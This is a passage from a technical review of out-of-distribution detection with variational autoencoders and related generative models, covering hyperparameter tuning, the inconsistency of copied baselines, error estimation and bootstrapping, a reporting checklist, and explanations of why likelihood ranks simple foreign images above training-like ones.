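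In 2022, Yewen Li and colleagues proposed an adaptive likelihood ratio that combines several layers of a hierarchical VAE instead of selecting one.

Ren and colleagues keep their tuning images separate from the test images. They tune on notMNIST for the Fashion-MNIST/MNIST pair and on grey-scale CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-10/SVHN pair. For the background model, they try three mutation rates (the share of pixels replaced at random) and three strengths of weight regularisation, and keep the combination with the best AUROC on the tuning set. This assumes that settings that work for one kind of out-of-distribution image also work for another.

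They also show how to tune without any real OOD images, by using Fashion-MNIST images with 2% of their pixels mutated as a substitute. Their results for the two approaches show how much the assumption matters:

| Tuning images | Mutation rate chosen | Regularisation chosen | AUROC on notMNIST | AUROC on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| notMNIST | 0.3 | 100 | 0.798 | 0.996 |
| Mutated Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 100 | 0.414 | 0.958 |

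The MNIST results support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the settings are easy to tune, but the settings in the second row do worse than guessing on notMNIST. Researchers who tuned on mutated images and tested only on MNIST would report 0.958 and miss this failure.

On the bacteria, the best mutation rate gave an AUROC of 0.763 on the tuning classes and 0.727 on the test classes. The test classes were probably harder to detect. Only four rates were tried, with 2,000 sequences from each group, so picking a rate that scored well by chance would explain at most about 0.01 of the drop.

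The test data may also have influenced how Ren and colleagues scaled pixel values. They trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST with the original pixel values and with values rescaled to between −1 and 1, and compared the two versions on MNIST, the out-of-distribution test set. The original values gave an AUROC of 0.994 after 50,000 training steps, while the rescaled values gave only 0.936 even after 600,000. They report the result with the original values for this pair, but use rescaling for CIFAR-10/SVHN because it gave more stable results.

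Xiao and colleagues try mutation rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for their VAE version of the background ratio and keep the "best one", but they don't say which images they used to judge this. If they used the OOD test sets, the choice favoured a competitor of their own score. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato fix the rate at 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST/MNIST and 0.15 for their other tests. They therefore don't use OOD images to choose the rate, but they assume that a rate suitable for PixelCNN++ also suits a VAE.

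### Why baselines cannot be copied between papers

On Fashion-MNIST/MNIST, Xiao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.201 for VAE likelihood, Havtorn and colleagues report 0.268, and Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato report 0.557. A new score with an AUROC of 0.6 would look like a large improvement over the first baseline and a small one over the third.

These gaps are too large to come from the choice of test images, which gives a standard error below 0.008 with 5,000 images from each dataset. Differences between the models are a more likely cause. For example, the models of Xiao and colleagues and Havtorn and colleagues differ in image format, decoder and number of latent layers. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato describe their convolutional VAE as the same as in earlier work, but it gives a very different result.

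Ordinary changes to a VAE can shift the baseline too, though not by as much. When Xiao and colleagues varied the number of channels and the weight $\beta$ of the KL term in training, the AUROC of likelihood on MNIST ranged from 0.110 to 0.237, well below 0.557.

Other scores vary just as much. These AUROCs come from the three papers above and from Ren and colleagues, and some are results of older work that Havtorn and colleagues quote:

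| Score | Pair | AUROC with different models |
|---|---|---|
| Background ratio | Fashion-MNIST/MNIST | 0.994 (PixelCNN++), 0.924 and 0.617 (two VAEs) |
| Background ratio | CIFAR-10/SVHN | 0.930 (PixelCNN++), 0.265 (VAE) |
| Input complexity | CIFAR-10/SVHN | 0.950 (Glow), 0.929 (PixelCNN++), 0.912 (VAE), 0.833 (hierarchical VAE) |
| WAIC | CIFAR-10/SVHN | 1.000 (Glow), 0.146 (PixelCNN++) |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10/SVHN | 0.991 and 0.728 (two classifiers) |

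The name of a score is not enough to identify a baseline. Even the two VAE results for the background ratio on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST differ by 0.307. Xiao and colleagues used a mutation rate of 0.3, and Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato used 0.2. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference in results.

Copying numbers from other papers also leads to mistakes. For WAIC with PixelCNN on CIFAR-10/SVHN, Havtorn and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.628, an AUPRC of 0.616 and an FPR80 of 0.657, citing Ren and colleagues. But Ren and colleagues report those figures for WAIC on bacterial DNA. Their figures for CIFAR-10/SVHN are 0.146, 0.343 and 0.956. The error makes WAIC look somewhat better than chance on CIFAR-10/SVHN, when its ranking is badly inverted.

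It is safer to run every baseline on one's own VAE, with the same test images. Before that, it helps to run the original code with the original model and check whether it reproduces the published figure. If it doesn't, the cause may be a detail that seemed unimportant. For example, rescaling the pixels for the PixelCNN++ of Ren and colleagues could give 0.936 instead of 0.994, even with no error in the code. Once the published figure has been reproduced, a poor result on the VAE points to the VAE rather than to a faulty copy of the method. If the figure can't be reproduced, the paper should give both figures and describe the attempt.

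### Separating the sources of variation

Repeating a test can change the result because the test images are different, the encoder draws different latent values, or training starts from a different random seed. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. Changing one of these three sources while keeping the other two fixed shows how much variation it causes.

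The effect of the images can be estimated from a single set of scores. For each OOD image, let $a$ be the share of ID images that score below it. For each ID image, let $b$ be the share of OOD images that score above it. Both $a$ and $b$ average to the AUROC. With $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$ for their variances over $m$ OOD and $n$ ID images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_a^2}{m} + \frac{s_b^2}{n}}$$

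In the ten-image example, where the OOD images score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 1 and the ID images score 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0, the values of $a$ are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, and the values of $b$ are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1. Their variances are 0.128 and 0.008, so the AUROC of 0.84 has a standard error of 0.165. Nearly all of this error comes from the OOD image that scores 1.

Likelihood regret has an AUROC of 0.875 on CIFAR-10/SVHN, from 5,000 images of each kind. If the scores were normal with equal spread, the standard error would be 0.0034. Whatever the distribution, it cannot exceed

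$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{\min(m,n)}}$$

where $A$ is the AUROC. Here the limit is 0.0047, so the standard error is about 0.004.

Each image gets its own random latent values, so the errors largely average out across thousands of images, and scoring the same images again should barely change the AUROC. But the noise still pulls the AUROC towards 0.5 every time. On Fashion-MNIST/MNIST, the hierarchical ratio of Havtorn and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.964 with one importance sample, 0.984 with 250 and 0.986 with 1,000. Some of the gain may come from the tighter bound rather than less noise. Either way, the number of samples is part of the score's definition, and a fair comparison uses the same number for both scores.

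Training is often the largest source of variation. Ren and colleagues trained their models ten times with different seeds. Without regularisation, the likelihood ratio had a mean AUROC of 0.973 on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST, followed by 0.031 in brackets. They call the bracketed figures standard errors, but 0.031 is too large to be one. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so ten results with this mean vary most when nine are 1 and one is 0.73, and even then the standard error is only 0.027. The bracketed figure is probably the standard deviation of the ten results, which would make the standard error of their mean about 0.01.

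A standard deviation of 0.031 is about eight times the 0.004 due to drawing 5,000 images. Most of the variation must come from the background model, because the likelihood of the main model alone varied by only 0.002. With a regularised background model, the standard deviation fell to 0.001 on this pair but was 0.042 on CIFAR-10/SVHN. These results come from PixelCNN++, but VAEs can vary by a similar amount. The four hierarchical VAEs of Williamson and colleagues compared earlier had standard deviations between 0.004 and 0.023 on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST.

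Xiao and colleagues don't report repeated runs, but their results for different values of $\beta$ hint at how much results vary between runs. The AUROC of likelihood regret on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST is 0.988 for $\beta=0.1$, 0.948 for 0.5, 0.988 for 1, 0.997 for 5 and 0.966 for 10. A real effect of $\beta$ probably wouldn't make AUROC fall, rise and fall again, so differences between training runs are a more plausible explanation. The standard deviation of the five results is 0.02.

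If $R$ training runs share the same test images, the standard error of their mean AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\mathrm{train}}^2}{R} + s_{\mathrm{images}}^2}$$

With standard deviations of 0.031 for training and 0.004 for images, the error is 0.0313 for one run and 0.0106 for ten. With unlimited test images, the error of a single run would still be 0.0310. Training again is therefore far more useful than testing on more images, but it is slow. On one graphics card, Havtorn and colleagues needed about two days to train their simpler hierarchical VAE and about a week to train BIVA, a larger one with ten layers.

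A paper with several runs should report the mean, not the best result. If results are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean AUROC of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.031, the best of ten would average about 0.92. When Ren and colleagues average over ensembles, they repeatedly sample the members from the same 30 trained models, and they warn that this can understate the error. Two ensembles of 20 models drawn from 30 share many members, so their results are bound to be similar.

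### Bootstrapping the difference between two scores

When two scores are tested on the same images, an unusual image often affects both AUROCs, so much of the sampling error cancels in their difference. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.004 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.0025. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.0057, which could make a real improvement look like noise.

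The bootstrap estimates this error without a formula, by drawing new test sets from the old one:

1. Save both scores for every image.
2. Draw as many OOD images as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Do the same for the ID images.
3. Compute both AUROCs on the images drawn, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and sort the differences.
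5. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of them.

Drawing different images for each score in step 2 would lose the benefit of pairing. The same procedure works for AUPRC and FPR80.

Suppose a second score matches the first on the ten images, except that it gives 2.5 to the OOD image that the first scored 6. Its AUROC is 18/25, or 0.72, which is 0.12 lower. A bootstrap draw of five OOD images misses that image with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%, and the two scores then have the same AUROC. The 95% range for the difference in AUROC therefore includes zero, as it should, because the first score's apparent advantage depends on a single image.

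This range reflects only the variation from the choice of images. To include variation from training, one can train several VAEs, compute both scores with each VAE to preserve the pairing, and also draw VAEs at random with replacement in step 2. With only three or four VAEs, the range will be unreliable, and listing the differences is more informative.

None of this is possible with figures from separate papers. On CIFAR-10/SVHN, the hierarchical ratio with BIVA has an AUROC of 0.891, which Havtorn and colleagues compare with the published 0.875 for likelihood regret. The gap of 0.016 is about four standard errors, counting only the sampling error from the test images, but it is smaller than the variation between training runs in several of the experiments above. The two figures also don't show how much of the gap comes from the score and how much from the larger VAE.

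### Checking the numbers against each other

A reader can find some errors without running any code. Xiao and colleagues give AUROCs for the same experiments in a figure and in a table:

| Pair | Score | Figure | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST/MNIST | Likelihood | 0.165 | 0.201 |
| Fashion-MNIST/MNIST | Likelihood regret | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10/SVHN | Likelihood | 0.161 | 0.193 |
| CIFAR-10/SVHN | Likelihood regret | 0.876 | 0.875 |

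The figure seems to use 1,000 images from each dataset, and the table uses 5,000. Even with the largest possible sampling errors, the gap between 0.999 and 0.988 is about six standard errors, and the two likelihood gaps are each more than two standard errors. The figure may therefore come from a different training run or different settings. The table is better to quote because it uses more images and covers all the scores.

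Havtorn and colleagues also tested the looser bound $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ by itself on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST. Its AUROC is 0.533 in the main table but 0.712 in the appendix, while its AUPRC (0.750) and FPR80 (0.548) are the same in both. They call it the best of the bounds, which is consistent only with 0.712, since $\mathcal{L}^{>1}$ has an AUROC of 0.593. But they also describe it as only slightly better than random, which is closer to 0.533.

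The AUPRC can settle the question. For a given AUROC of $A$, the ranking with the highest AUPRC puts a share $A$ of the positives above all negatives and the rest below them. Precision is then 1 up to a recall of $A$, and $r/(r+1)$ at any higher recall $r$ in a balanced test. With few ties,

$$\mathrm{AUPRC} \;\le\; A + \int_A^1 \frac{r}{r+1}\,dr \;=\; 1 + \ln\frac{1+A}{2}$$

With an AUROC of 0.533, the AUPRC can be at most 0.734, so 0.750 is impossible. With an AUROC of 0.712, the maximum is 0.844, so 0.750 is possible. The appendix is therefore probably right and the main table wrong. This check works whichever class is positive. FPR80 allows a similar check. If FPR80 equals $F$, the AUROC must lie between $0.8(1-F)$ and $1-0.2F$.

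A paper's text can also disagree with its tables or appendix, which matters especially to anyone repeating the work. Havtorn and colleagues say in the main text that their hierarchical VAE for colour images has four latent layers, but the appendix describes three. Anyone rebuilding that model has to find out how many layers it needs, and can check the released code. Xiao and colleagues write that the background ratio has an AUROC of 0.28 on CIFAR-10/SVHN, while their table gives 0.265. They may have read the neighbouring column, for the Mahalanobis score, which has 0.279, but the error doesn't change any conclusion.

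### A reporting checklist

A paper on OOD detection with a VAE should include:

- **Data:** the split and number of images for every dataset, and all resizing, channel conversion and binarisation.
- **Model:** the number and size of the latent layers, the decoder's output distribution, the scaling of the inputs and the length of training.
- **Score:** its formula and sign, the number of latent samples, and any optimisation steps and learning rate.
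- **Tuning:** every setting tried, and the images that decided the choice. If there are only a few options, such as two values of $k$, results for all of them.
- **Metrics:** the positive class, the proportion of OOD images, the function that computed AUPRC and the rule for ties.
- **Results:** AUROC, AUPRC and FPR80 for each OOD dataset separately, in both directions of a pair where possible, with the ID dataset tested against itself as a control.
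- **Threshold:** the share of OOD images detected at a false alarm rate set on held-out ID images.
- **Baselines:** likelihood and competing scores on the same VAE and the same images. Figures copied from other papers need a label with the model that produced them.
- **Repeated runs:** the number of training runs and the result of each, with a mean and a spread that the paper clearly labels as a standard deviation or a standard error.
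- **Comparisons:** a paired bootstrap range for any difference that the paper interprets.
- **Files:** the code, the trained models and both groups' scores for every image, so that others can recompute the metrics with a different positive class, prevalence or threshold.

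## What the published results show and why likelihood fails

Several scores correct the inverted rankings that likelihood produces on the usual dataset pairs. Larger comparisons show how well each correction generalizes, and the cases where the corrections fail help explain what a VAE's likelihood measures.

### Seven scores on the same VAEs

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues compared seven scores on the same VAEs, which avoids the differences between models that make most comparisons unreliable. They trained VAEs on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and tested them on 19 dataset pairs.

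| Score | Pairs with AUROC below 0.5 | Lowest AUROC | Pair with the lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood regret, refitting the encoder | 0 | 0.691 | CIFAR-10/LSUN |
| Likelihood regret, refitting the latent variables | 0 | 0.640 | CIFAR-10/LSUN |
| Complexity with PNG | 3 | 0.032 | CIFAR-10/noise |
| Complexity with JPEG2000 | 3 | 0.054 | CIFAR-10/noise |
| Background ratio | 4 | 0.136 | SVHN/constant |
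| Mahalanobis and reconstruction | 4 | 0.027 | CIFAR-10/MNIST |
| Likelihood | 8 | 0.008 | CIFAR-10/MNIST |

Likelihood regret is the only method that never inverts the ranking. Refitting the encoder raises AUROC from 0.201 to 0.988 on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST and from 0.193 to 0.875 on CIFAR-10/SVHN. Xiao and colleagues conclude from such results that regret performs well "without any failure case", but the full results for the CIFAR-10 VAE make this harder to accept. The table compares regret (with the encoder refitted) to the PNG complexity score on five OOD sets.

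| OOD set | Regret: AUROC | AUPRC | FPR80 | PNG: AUROC | AUPRC | FPR80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.875 | 0.841 | 0.18 | 0.912 | 0.922 | 0.05 |
| LSUN | 0.691 | 0.681 | 0.46 | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.50 |
| CelebA | 0.714 | 0.715 | 0.37 | 0.641 | 0.572 | 0.55 |
| Noise | 0.994 | 0.940 | 0.02 | 0.032 | 0.313 | 0.99 |
| Constant | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same score is better by all three metrics on every set, but the size of the gap depends on the metric. On SVHN the AUROCs differ by only 0.037, but regret's FPR80 is more than three times PNG's. If OOD is the positive class, as seems likely in this paper, regret flags 18% of the photographs when it catches 80% of the house numbers, while PNG flags 5%.

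The PNG score does much worse on the remaining house numbers. The area above its ROC curve is 0.088, and the first 80% of house numbers contribute at most 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 of that. The remaining fifth therefore contributes at least 0.048, so on average these house numbers rank below at least about 24% of the photographs. The PNG score is much less useful for catching nearly all house numbers than its FPR80 suggests.

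On LSUN, a regret threshold that catches 80% of the OOD pictures also flags 46% of CIFAR-10 images. This is better than random guessing, which would flag 80%, but few users could tolerate so many false alarms. If the scores for both datasets were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.691 would mean that a detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches about 17% of the LSUN pictures. The same calculation gives 20% for CelebA. These are rough estimates, since the reported FPR80 values don't quite fit that assumption.

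The claim that regret has no failure case is therefore true only if "failure" means an inverted ranking. Xiao and colleagues also say that regret is always either the best score or very close to it. On SVHN/CIFAR-10, however, its AUROC is 0.924, lower than that of the background ratio (0.936), the Mahalanobis score (0.955) and plain likelihood (0.982).

Xiao and colleagues suggest that scores that worked with other generative models fail with VAEs because a VAE's likelihoods span a narrower range, which leaves a smaller gap for a corrected score to use. Their CIFAR-10 results fit this. In their table of bits per dimension, the VAE's value is 1.86 higher for noise than for CIFAR-10 images, while Glow's is 5.33 higher. That is a large difference between the models even if the VAE's figures are really in nats. But a narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because on Fashion-MNIST the gap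 is almost the same for the VAE (5.69) and Glow (5.71), and the PNG score still has an AUROC of only 0.453 on Fashion-MNIST/noise.

The failures also occur with models other than VAEs. When Xiao and colleagues computed a complexity score with Glow in the less usual directions, its AUROC was 0.633 on MNIST/Fashion-MNIST and 0.518 on SVHN/CIFAR-10. The paper that introduced the score had not reported those tests.

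### Hierarchical and Bayesian VAEs

The hierarchical likelihood ratio that Havtorn and colleagues introduced in 2021 does about as well as regret on the usual pairs. On Fashion-MNIST/MNIST, it has an AUROC of 0.984 with 250 samples and 0.986 with 1,000. On CIFAR-10/SVHN, the size of the model matters more:

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | FPR80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hierarchical VAE | 0.811 | 0.837 | 0.394 |
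| BIVA, with ten latent layers | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.172 |

The ratio's lowest reported AUROC on any pair is 0.811, which looks better than regret's 0.691. However, the ratio's paper used OOD images to help choose how many layers to replace, and its colour tests used only CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It didn't test LSUN or CelebA, the two sets on which regret performs worst.

The ratio also does somewhat worse than the ELBO where likelihood already works. On SVHN/CIFAR-10, AUROC falls from 0.992 with the ELBO to 0.939 with the ratio, and FPR80 rises from 0.004 to 0.052. This loss is small compared with the gain on CIFAR-10/SVHN, but someone who expects only complex out-of-distribution images would do better with the ELBO.

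Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato also improve on their own likelihood baseline with the disagreement between sampled VAEs. Each entry gives AUROC followed by FPR80, for the better of their two versions:

| Test | Likelihood | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST/MNIST | 0.557, 0.703 | 0.921, 0.082 |
| SVHN/CIFAR-10 | 0.574, 0.634 | 0.814, 0.310 |
| Withheld Fashion-MNIST classes | 0.565, 0.683 | 0.693, 0.540 |

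The middle row needs caution because plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.982 on that pair with the VAE of Xiao and colleagues and 0.992 with that of Havtorn and colleagues. In that row, disagreement beats an unusually weak baseline but doesn't reach the AUROC that an ordinary ELBO achieves elsewhere.

The last row is more informative because the withheld classes resemble the training classes in style. Disagreement's lead over likelihood shrinks from 0.364 on MNIST to 0.128 here. AUROC is about 0.7 for regret on LSUN and CelebA and for disagreement on withheld clothes, although the models and scores are quite different. In these tests, VAEs detect foreign images well when the images differ from the training data in style or complexity, but poorly when the main difference is in what the images show.

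### VAEs beside classifiers and diffusion models

Detectors with more information do better on CIFAR-10/SVHN. Havtorn and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.991 for a Mahalanobis distance computed in a classifier, which uses class labels, and 0.984 for Outlier Exposure, which trains on a large set of unrelated images. Their best result is 0.891. Their table therefore contradicts their claim that their approach outperforms all supervised approaches that use labels. Even on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST, one classifier reaches 0.986 against 0.984 for their ratio with 250 samples, so it would be fairer to say that the ratio comes close on that pair without any labels.

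The gap is wider for natural photographs. ODIN, the classifier-based method that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested, had an AUROC of 0.979 on LSUN, compared with 0.691 for regret. The two groups may have prepared the LSUN pictures differently, and resizing alone can make pictures easier to detect. Still, labels very likely help, because a classifier has to learn what distinguishes a frog from a truck, while a VAE has to reproduce every pixel.

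By 2025, VAE results on the usual pairs were not clearly better than those of 2021. The four hierarchical VAEs of Williamson and colleagues discussed earlier had mean AUROCs from 0.905 to 0.925 on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST, below the 0.986 reported in 2021. Their recommended CIFAR-10 model had an FPR80 of 0.236 on SVHN, between those of the two older models in the table above. Different architectures and training runs may explain these differences, so they don't show that VAEs have become worse.

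Much recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an input step by step. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) describes several ways to turn such a model into a detector. One adds noise to an image at several levels, uses the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. Another corrects the model's likelihood for image complexity, much as the PNG score does for a VAE. A third measures how fast the model's path from an image towards pure noise changes and how sharply it bends.

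Järve and colleagues pass each image through a ResNet-18 classifier and keep its last hidden layer, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture shows. They then train a diffusion model on these lists instead of on the images, and use its likelihood as the score. The AUROC is 0.869 on CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100, where both datasets contain small photographs of everyday things but have different classes. It is 0.731 when the two datasets swap roles.

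A plain likelihood can therefore do fairly well on a hard pair of datasets when it is computed on a classifier's features instead of pixels. The paper's stated aim is to show that density-based methods in such a space can compete with others, not to claim superior performance. The result doesn't settle whether diffusion models are better than VAEs at this task, because the classifier's labels may explain most of the performance. A VAE trained on the same features would be the natural comparison.

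### Explaining inverted rankings: shared low-level features

Havtorn and colleagues tested their explanation, that datasets share low-level features such as edges, by training one hierarchical VAE on Fashion-MNIST and another on MNIST. They fed the same images to both and compared the encoders layer by layer. The features in the early layers were strongly correlated between the models, so both had learned to represent strokes and edges in much the same way. The correlation dropped in later layers.

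Replacing the encoder's lower layers with the decoder's predictions gives more evidence. The table shows the average bits per dimension for an image as more layers come from the decoder. Lower values mean the model assigns the image a higher likelihood.

| Layers replaced | Simple VAE: CIFAR-10 | Simple VAE: SVHN | BIVA: CIFAR-10 | BIVA: SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.74 | 2.62 | 3.46 | 2.35 |
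| 1 | 17.8 | 10.2 | 8.74 | 6.62 |
| 2 | 54.3 | 64.0 | 19.7 | 25.1 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 93.9 | 37.3 | 59.0 |

SVHN images still get a higher likelihood than the photographs when at most one layer is missing. Once two are missing, both models correctly assign the photographs a higher likelihood. The information that raised the likelihood of the house numbers must have been in the lowest layers.

An appendix gives a mathematical argument that the lowest layer dominates the likelihood because it has the most dimensions. The argument assumes a deterministic decoder, and the matrices as printed are larger than their rank, so their determinants would be zero. With the dimensions corrected, it is still plausible that layers with more dimensions contribute more, but the experiments are better evidence for this.

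Shared features explain why a VAE can describe images from other datasets, but not why it assigns them a higher likelihood than images from its own. If LSUN photographs have the same kinds of edges and textures as CIFAR-10 images, we would expect their likelihoods to be about the same, which matches the AUROC of 0.494 that Xiao and colleagues found. The AUROC of 0.008 on MNIST needs a further explanation.

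### Simple images that cost few bits

Part of the explanation is probably that some images take fewer bits to describe than the training images. Suppose a model predicts each pixel value with a bell curve whose width is fitted to photographs. A photograph's pixel values scatter around the centres of these curves, which adds an average of $\tfrac12\log_2 e$, or 0.72 bits, per value. A smooth image whose pixel values all fall exactly on the centres doesn't need these extra bits. With 3,072 values, it takes about 2,200 fewer bits than an average photograph, even though the model was not trained on anything like it.

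Three findings support this account. With the CIFAR-10 VAE, likelihood performs worst on digits, clothes and house numbers, which are all simpler than photographs. Subtracting the PNG length corrects exactly these cases, raising AUROC on MNIST from 0.008 to 0.994. The problem mostly disappears when the datasets are swapped so that the VAE is trained on the simpler one.

But simple images don't always get a high likelihood. The Fashion-MNIST VAE of Xiao and colleagues gave images of a single shade a lower likelihood (4.21 bits per dimension) than images of clothes (3.20), probably because Fashion-MNIST contains large areas of black but few large areas of even mid-grey. Glow needed only 1.35 bits per dimension for the same single-shade images, so the kind of model matters as well.

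The CIFAR-10 VAE gives constant images a much higher average log-likelihood than SVHN images, but likelihood's AUROC is slightly better on constant images (0.258 against 0.193). Some constant images must therefore have a lower likelihood than many photographs, perhaps because they have garish colours that are rare in CIFAR-10. A VAE's likelihood is higher for images that are predictable given what it learned in training, and a compressor such as PNG measures this predictability only approximately.

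### High density away from typical images

In many dimensions, the point with the highest density can be far from where samples usually fall, as with the centre of the Gaussian described earlier. The smooth image in the bell-curve example is such a point. Each of its pixels has the most probable value, but a real photograph almost never has that value at every pixel. On this view, the model may be correct to give the smooth image a high density, and the mistake is to treat high density as a sign that an image belongs to the training distribution.

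If this were the main problem, a typicality score should solve it, because that score flags likelihoods that are either too high or too low. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato tried one with their VAEs. Its AUROC was 0.482 on both Fashion-MNIST/MNIST and the withheld classes, and 0.395 on SVHN/CIFAR-10, no better than guessing in any test.

This doesn't decisively refute typicality, because likelihood was not inverted in their models. The likelihoods of the two groups overlapped, so there was little to detect in either tail. The VAE of Xiao and colleagues would be a fairer test, since it gives almost all digits higher likelihoods than almost all photographs. Even with that VAE, typicality couldn't help detect LSUN images, because their likelihoods lie in the same range as those of CIFAR-10.

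### Imperfect density estimates

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato blame the models instead. Ordinary training picks one of the many decoders that fit the training images, so the likelihood of an OOD image depends partly on which decoder training happened to pick. They argue that perfect density estimators would all assign a low likelihood to an OOD input.

Their disagreement score supports the first half of this argument, since models do disagree more about digits than about clothes. Their baseline supports it too, since likelihood had an AUROC of 0.557 on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST in their tests and 0.201 in those of Xiao and colleagues. Both sets of tests used nominally the same datasets, so properties of the images can't fully explain the difference, and the models or the likelihood estimates must have contributed.

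The published results give less support to the idea that better estimates would remove the inversion. BIVA fits CIFAR-10 better than the simple hierarchical VAE does, by 0.28 bits per dimension. If poor fit caused the inversion, SVHN's advantage should have shrunk, but it barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.11 bits. Changes to the simpler VAEs of Xiao and colleagues didn't help either. Across eight variants with different KL weights and numbers of channels, the AUROC of likelihood on CIFAR-10/SVHN stayed between 0.153 and 0.203.

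Glow and PixelCNN compute exact likelihoods, yet they also assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones on the same dataset pairs, so the gap between the ELBO and the true likelihood doesn't explain the failure either.

None of these models is close to perfect, so the experiments can't show how a perfect one would behave. We can learn more about that case from mathematics.

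### Why a perfect density can still fail

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020), Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argue that low density can't define an anomaly, because density depends on how one writes the data down. When a one-to-one change of variables turns $x$ into $y$, the density changes by a factor that measures how much the change stretches the space at that point:

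$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|$$

Suppose a machine records vibrations by their period $T$ in seconds, and that the periods of normal vibrations have density $e^{-T}$. Someone else records the same vibrations by their frequency, $1/T$. The change-of-variables formula gives a density of $T^2e^{-T}$ for the frequency.

| Vibration | Density by period | Density by frequency |
|---|---|---|
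| Period 0.5 s, frequency 2 Hz | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Period 2 s, frequency 0.5 Hz | 0.14 | 0.54 |

The slow vibration is more unusual when measured by period, but the fast one is more unusual when measured by frequency, even though both densities are correct and describe the same machine. If we instead record each period $T$ as $1-e^{-T}$, every vibration has the same density, so we can't use density to tell which ones are unusual.

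Järve and colleagues draw attention to the same dependence, and it is one reason why they moved from pixels to a classifier's features.

Changing the format of digital images can change their order by likelihood, as the change of variables did for the vibrations. A VAE with 256 levels per value gives each image a probability instead of a density, so renaming the images one by one wouldn't change those probabilities as long as the set of possible images is fixed. But resizing, binarising or removing colour merges many different images into one and adds up their probabilities, which can change their order.

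### When low density is the best possible score

Järve and colleagues also prove that if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed, ranking inputs by low ID density gives the highest possible AUROC. This result seems to support using likelihood after all.

The proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics. With $p_O$ for the density of OOD inputs and $p_I$ for that of ID inputs, it says that the ratio

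$$r(x) = \frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}$$

gives the highest true positive rate at every false positive rate. No other score can have a higher ROC curve at any point. If OOD inputs are uniform, $p_O(x)$ is a constant $c$, and the ratio becomes $c/p_I(x)$. Ranking inputs by this ratio is the same as ranking them from the lowest ID density to the highest, so AUROC is as high as it can be. It need not be 1, because the two distributions may overlap.

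This result is compatible with Le Lan and Dinh's argument, because "uniform" also depends on the way one writes the data down. A change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{p_O(x)\,|dx/dy|}{p_I(x)\,|dx/dy|} = \frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}$$

The best score is therefore the same for period and frequency, but density alone matches it only in the representation in which foreign vibrations are spread evenly. The density by period is the right choice if these vibrations are equally likely at every period within some range, and the density by frequency is right if they are equally likely at every frequency. So choosing a representation means assuming how foreign inputs are distributed.

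For images described by their pixels, a uniform distribution means random noise. The theorem therefore predicts that likelihood will detect noise very well, and it does, with an AUROC of 1 for all three VAEs of Xiao and colleagues. Images of house numbers are very far from uniformly distributed, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that likelihood will detect them.

The same ratio shows what the corrected scores assume. Written as a likelihood ratio, the complexity score becomes

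$$-\log_2 p_\theta(x) - C(x) = \log_2\frac{2^{-C(x)}}{p_\theta(x)}$$

This is the best possible score if foreign images follow the compressor's distribution, in which simple images are common and noise is extremely rare. It explains why the PNG score fails on noise and why likelihood fails on digits. The background ratio relies on a similar assumption, that foreign images follow the background model's distribution.

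Järve and colleagues suspect that one can always transform the space so that OOD inputs become uniformly distributed, but they leave the question for later work. Such a transformation exists for many continuous distributions, but constructing it requires knowing the distribution of OOD inputs, which users don't know. They also cite a theorem by Fang and colleagues that no method can learn to detect every kind of OOD input perfectly from ID data alone. A VAE score that works without OOD examples still depends on an assumption about OOD inputs, even if it is unstated.

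### From image pairs to bacteria

Ren and colleagues tested the same methods on a usual image pair and on a practical task, detecting newly discovered bacteria from DNA fragments. Few other studies make this comparison. None of the models is a VAE, so the results are more informative about the test than about any VAE score.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST/MNIST: AUROC | Bacteria: AUROC | Bacteria: FPR80 |
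|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.626 | 0.661 |
| Background ratio | 0.994 | 0.755 | 0.474 |
| Highest class probability | 0.734 | 0.634 | 0.669 |
| ODIN (adapted for DNA) | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.550 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.695 | 0.570 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.525 | 0.747 |
| Classifier for perturbed inputs | 0.455 | 0.635 | 0.619 |

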